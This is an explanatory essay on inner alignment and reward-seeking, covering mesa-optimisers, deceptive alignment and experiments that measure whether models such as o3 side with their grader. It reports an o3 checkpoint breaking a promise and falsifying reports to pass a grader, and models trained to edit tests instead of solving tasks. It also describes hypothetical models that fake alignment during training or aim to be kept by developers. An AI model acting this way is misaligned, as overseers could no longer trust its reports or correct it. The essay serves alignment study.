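Hubinger and colleagues (2019), who defined the base objective as the criterion by which training selects among systems, also considered what happens if the selected system is itself an optimiser. An optimiser, in their sense, searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that do well by an objective represented inside it. They call an optimiser produced by another optimiser a *mesa-optimiser*, and its objective the *mesa-objective*. *Inner alignment* is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective. This problem would remain even if people had solved outer alignment and written down exactly what they wanted.

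A search over algorithms might find one that itself searches, partly because searching can take less code than storing answers. Suppose a program has to get through mazes with 20 two-way forks each. Storing a route takes 20 bits per maze, so 1,000 mazes take 20,000 bits. A routine that works out the route from a map might take 2,000 bits however many mazes there are, which makes it shorter than storage for more than 100 mazes. It can also handle mazes that weren't in the training set.

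AutoML-Zero shows that a search over programs can produce an optimiser. Once the score covered enough tasks, the evolved programs stopped storing answers and used backpropagation, an optimisation method with its own training loss. It is less clear whether ordinary neural network training also produces an optimiser, and whether that optimiser's objective would concern anything beyond the task.

Nothing in the selection process forces the learner's objective to match the criterion that selected it. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success but produced people who pursue many other things and use contraception. They are most concerned about *deceptive alignment*. If a system with a different objective understood that it was in training, it would have a reason to score well to avoid being changed, and it might behave differently after training.

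### Does gradient descent favour inner search?

Critics doubt that this account fits gradient descent, the method that trains most neural networks. Evolution can copy and test a whole program, but gradient descent makes many small changes to one set of weights, each in a direction that reduces the current error. A working search must propose options, predict their results and compare them. A partly formed search may not reduce the error, so gradient descent would not develop it. Simple heuristics reduce the error from the start, and once they work well, they leave little error for a search to correct.

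In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries things and training strengthens whatever computation led to high reward. A related argument is that this computation does not have to represent reward. *Physics of RL*, an essay that models this kind of training, grants that in the extreme case a model could just memorise a table of good actions for every training environment.

These arguments are good reasons not to assume that every capable model contains a search. They are weaker against searches that can develop gradually, since looking one step ahead may help a model before it can look ten steps ahead. Kempner Institute's *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* describes agents without a planning component that developed "implicit future planning" while foraging in a simulated world. Performance scores alone did not reveal this, and the researchers needed methods from neuroscience to detect it.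 The result shows that training can produce foresight that nobody built in, though implicit planning is not the same as an explicit search for the best plan. Language models that reason in writing can also compare options in that writing, so they don't need a complete search routine inside the network.

The coin agent did not need internal search to go wrong, since a habit of running right was enough. Whether a system searches internally therefore matters mainly for how resourcefully it would pursue the wrong goal.

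### When the winner builds further optimisers

The problem can repeat at lower levels. When hyperagents designed rewards for a simulated robot, a mismatch could arise in three places: the hyperagent might not pursue what the outer search measured, the reward function might not express the hyperagent's goal, and the robot might learn a habit that only happened to earn the reward.

If the aim survived each step with a probability of 95%, it would survive ten steps with a probability of about 60%, assuming that the steps fail independently and nobody corrects any errors. A capable builder might do better than 95%, but that would help people only if it had the right aim, because a builder with a slightly wrong aim would have good reason to pass on its own version accurately. This regress differs from the regress of standards, which is about what justifies a criterion rather than whether the criterion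 is passed on.

A Gödel machine would avoid the problem in principle, because it accepts a rewrite only after proving that the rewrite and its consequences score higher on the original utility function. If the proof were correct, the new software's objective would not matter. The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors test behaviour instead, so they lack this guarantee.

People can also skip the intermediate levels and test the final product against their own criterion. For example, someone who only needs a robot to walk can check whether it walks. This works less well if the product will act in situations that nobody can test, or will build further systems after the test.

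### Three things a model could have learned

For a model that a grader scored during training, there are at least three possibilities. (The grader may be a person, a program or another model.)

| What the model's behaviour depends on | When the grader rewards the right thing | When the grader is wrong | When nobody is grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people want | Does the right thing | Does the right thing | Does the right thing |
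| What the grader rewards | Does the right thing | Repeats the grader's mistake | Hard to predict |
| A habit that worked in training | Does the right thing | Right if the habit fits | Right if the habit fits |

In the second row, the model has adopted the score used to select it as its goal, which researchers call *reward-seeking*. In the first column, this looks the same as doing what people want, so ordinary test results cannot distinguish the two.

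Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for a way to tell them apart. Under their definition, a model seeks reward to the extent that changing its beliefs about the grader changes its behaviour, whether or not the model wants anything.

### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs about what a grader rewards by training them further on about 4,600 invented documents per claim, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. They didn't just state the claim in the prompt because a capable model may disbelieve it or recognise it as a test, and then act as it thinks the testers would like. The documents described what a grader rewards but never showed a model acting on it, because the model being trained could then have copied the behaviour.

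Changing one belief at a time did not work. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain style of code may conclude that users like it too, and adopt the style for their sake. The researchers therefore gave the grader and another authority opposite preferences. One copy of the model learned that the grader $G$ prefers feature $f$ and that a rival authority $D$ prefers the alternative, $\neg f$. A second copy learned the reverse. If $R$ is how often the model's output has the feature, the measure is

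$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the rival's. The rivals were users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, which served as a control. The features were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks in code, so neither choice was better.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method by training three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the company's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified what each version had learned to please. The grader-pleasing version had a gap of 81 percentage points when the rival was the user. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original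 model's existing preference for the grader. They may be right, and training did move the gap towards users, but the result suggests that a change in the gap is better evidence than its size.

### Results from o3

The main experiment measured such a change. It used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every pair of authorities, three features and both directions, then tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew during the run against all three rivals. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority in general. The trend was clear on short Python tasks and mixed on two of the other sets.

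A second test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could not finish its task without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

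The late checkpoint usually sided with the grader in both conditions. It kept its promise in the second, but apparently because it believed the grader rewarded honesty. In a transcript the researchers picked as an example from the first condition, the model recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that an honest answer would fail the tests, made the promise and broke it. The pattern also appeared in a second task, where the model could succeed only by falsifying reports.

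Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained two open models on coding tasks where they learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problem. This training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 points to 86 in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so the training seems to have taught something more general than those tricks.

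### How far the evidence goes

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can move a model towards its grader's preferences, but it comes from one run of one model, mostly on short tasks, and the measurement requires further training that might have side effects. The study also cannot show why a model follows the grader, because a model that values approval for its own sake and a deceptively aligned one that seeks approval to protect another aim would both produce a large gap.

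*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt in December to reproduce the finding on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The attempt used the same method, but the effect did not appear. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the invented documents may not have changed the model's beliefs enough. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret, because they had needed many attempts to make the documents work.

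Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 has an internal representation of graders, and that suppressing it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This suggests that the representation helped the model earn reward, but it does not show that the model would side with a grader against its developers.

Training could also favour aims other than grader approval. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that some related motivations are at least as plausible and carry different risks. For example, a model that aimed to be the version its developers keep could earn the same scores as one that sought reward on each task.

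### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* offers a simple account of how reward-seeking could spread. Let $p$ be the share of attempts in which a model reasons about its reward, $s$ its average reward on those attempts, and $l$ its average reward on the others, where it relies on habits specific to one environment. Its expected reward is

$$\bar{r} = p\,s + (1-p)\,l.$$

If training follows the slope of this expression, it changes the log-odds of $p$ at a rate proportional to

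$$p(1-p)(s-l).$$

Reward-seeking grows while $s$ is greater than $l$, but very slowly if it starts out rare. Meanwhile the local habits improve, and once $l$ reaches $s$, reward-seeking no longer has an advantage.

Adding environments can change the outcome if reasoning about reward carries over between environments and local habits do not. Suppose the model initially reasons about reward in one attempt in 1,000, and these attempts earn 0.2 more reward than the others for 1,000 steps, until the habits earn as much. While $p$ is small, the formula implies that $1/p$ falls by about 0.2 per step with a learning rate of 1. If each additional environment adds a tenth of that effect, the results are as follows.

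| Number of environments | Fall in $1/p$ | Attempts that reason about reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | From 1,000 to 800 | 0.13% |
| 11 | From 1,000 to 600 | 0.17% |
| 31 | From 1,000 to 200 | 0.5% |
| More than about 41 | Towards its minimum of 1 | Most |

If the model had started out seeking reward in one attempt in 10,000, reward-seeking would have taken about 491 environments to take over. The rarer it is at the start, the more varied training has to be before this happens. The essay's fuller simulations, in which environments differ and skills improve at different speeds, show the same pattern.

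Among other simplifications, the model assumes that better local habits do not make reward-seeking attempts more successful, and that reasoning about reward has no drawbacks. One reader objected that if reward-seeking only works by relying on local skills, training would do better to improve those skills directly. Another pointed out that arithmetic also carries over between environments, though it has nothing to do with seeking reward. The second objection seems especially important. Varied training should favour anything that works widely, which may include trying to do what the user asked. The model would then predict that training favours reward-seeking over this only where the two differ in how much reward they earn, how common they are or how quickly they are learned.

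Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026), which Teun van der Weij and colleagues wrote with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more formal account. *Trait Selection Decomposition* treats a model's tendencies as traits that become more or less common during training, and measures the separate pressures that change them. The researchers argue that these measurements offer a shared way to compare and test arguments about training, which have so far been mostly qualitative.

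Van der Weij and colleagues report verifying the framework in experiments on several reinforcement learning setups. The o3 results are compatible with the idea that varied training favours reward-seeking but do not test it, because Højmark and colleagues followed a single run over time. A direct test would compare runs that used the same amount of computing and differed only in how many kinds of task they included. *Physics of RL* suggests starting with small language models, where researchers could set the initial rate of reward-seeking and its advantage.

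### Is the right criterion enough?

For a simple tool such as a spam filter, the right selection criterion may be almost enough. It doesn't matter what the filter pursues, if anything, as long as it correctly sorts the emails it receives in use. The remaining danger is underspecification, which the office could reduce by adding emails from hijacked accounts and new customers to its validation data.

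More varied cases would also have helped with the coin agent, since always running right would have scored poorly if the coin had been placed at random. They may not help with a reward-seeking model. If it correctly predicts what the grader will reward in each new case, it scores as well as a model that does what people want, and training does not favor the second. A better grader would prevent the mistakes in the middle column of the table, but it would not determine what the model does when nobody is grading. The same is true of learned criteria, because a reviewer that improves along with a coding agent still selects the agent by what the reviewer can observe.

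Supplying the right criterion is therefore not enough for systems that will act where nobody can check them. People also need evidence about what a system's good behaviour depends on. The criterion still matters, because an agent that faithfully pursued a bad one would do harm too.

Højmark and colleagues suggest tracking the grader gap throughout training, since a sudden rise might show that the grader had begun to reward something its developers did not intend. The gap is more useful as an audit that plays no part in selection. Adding it to the score would create pressure to keep it small, as with any other score, and a model that recognised the invented documents could do so without becoming any less of a reward-seeker.
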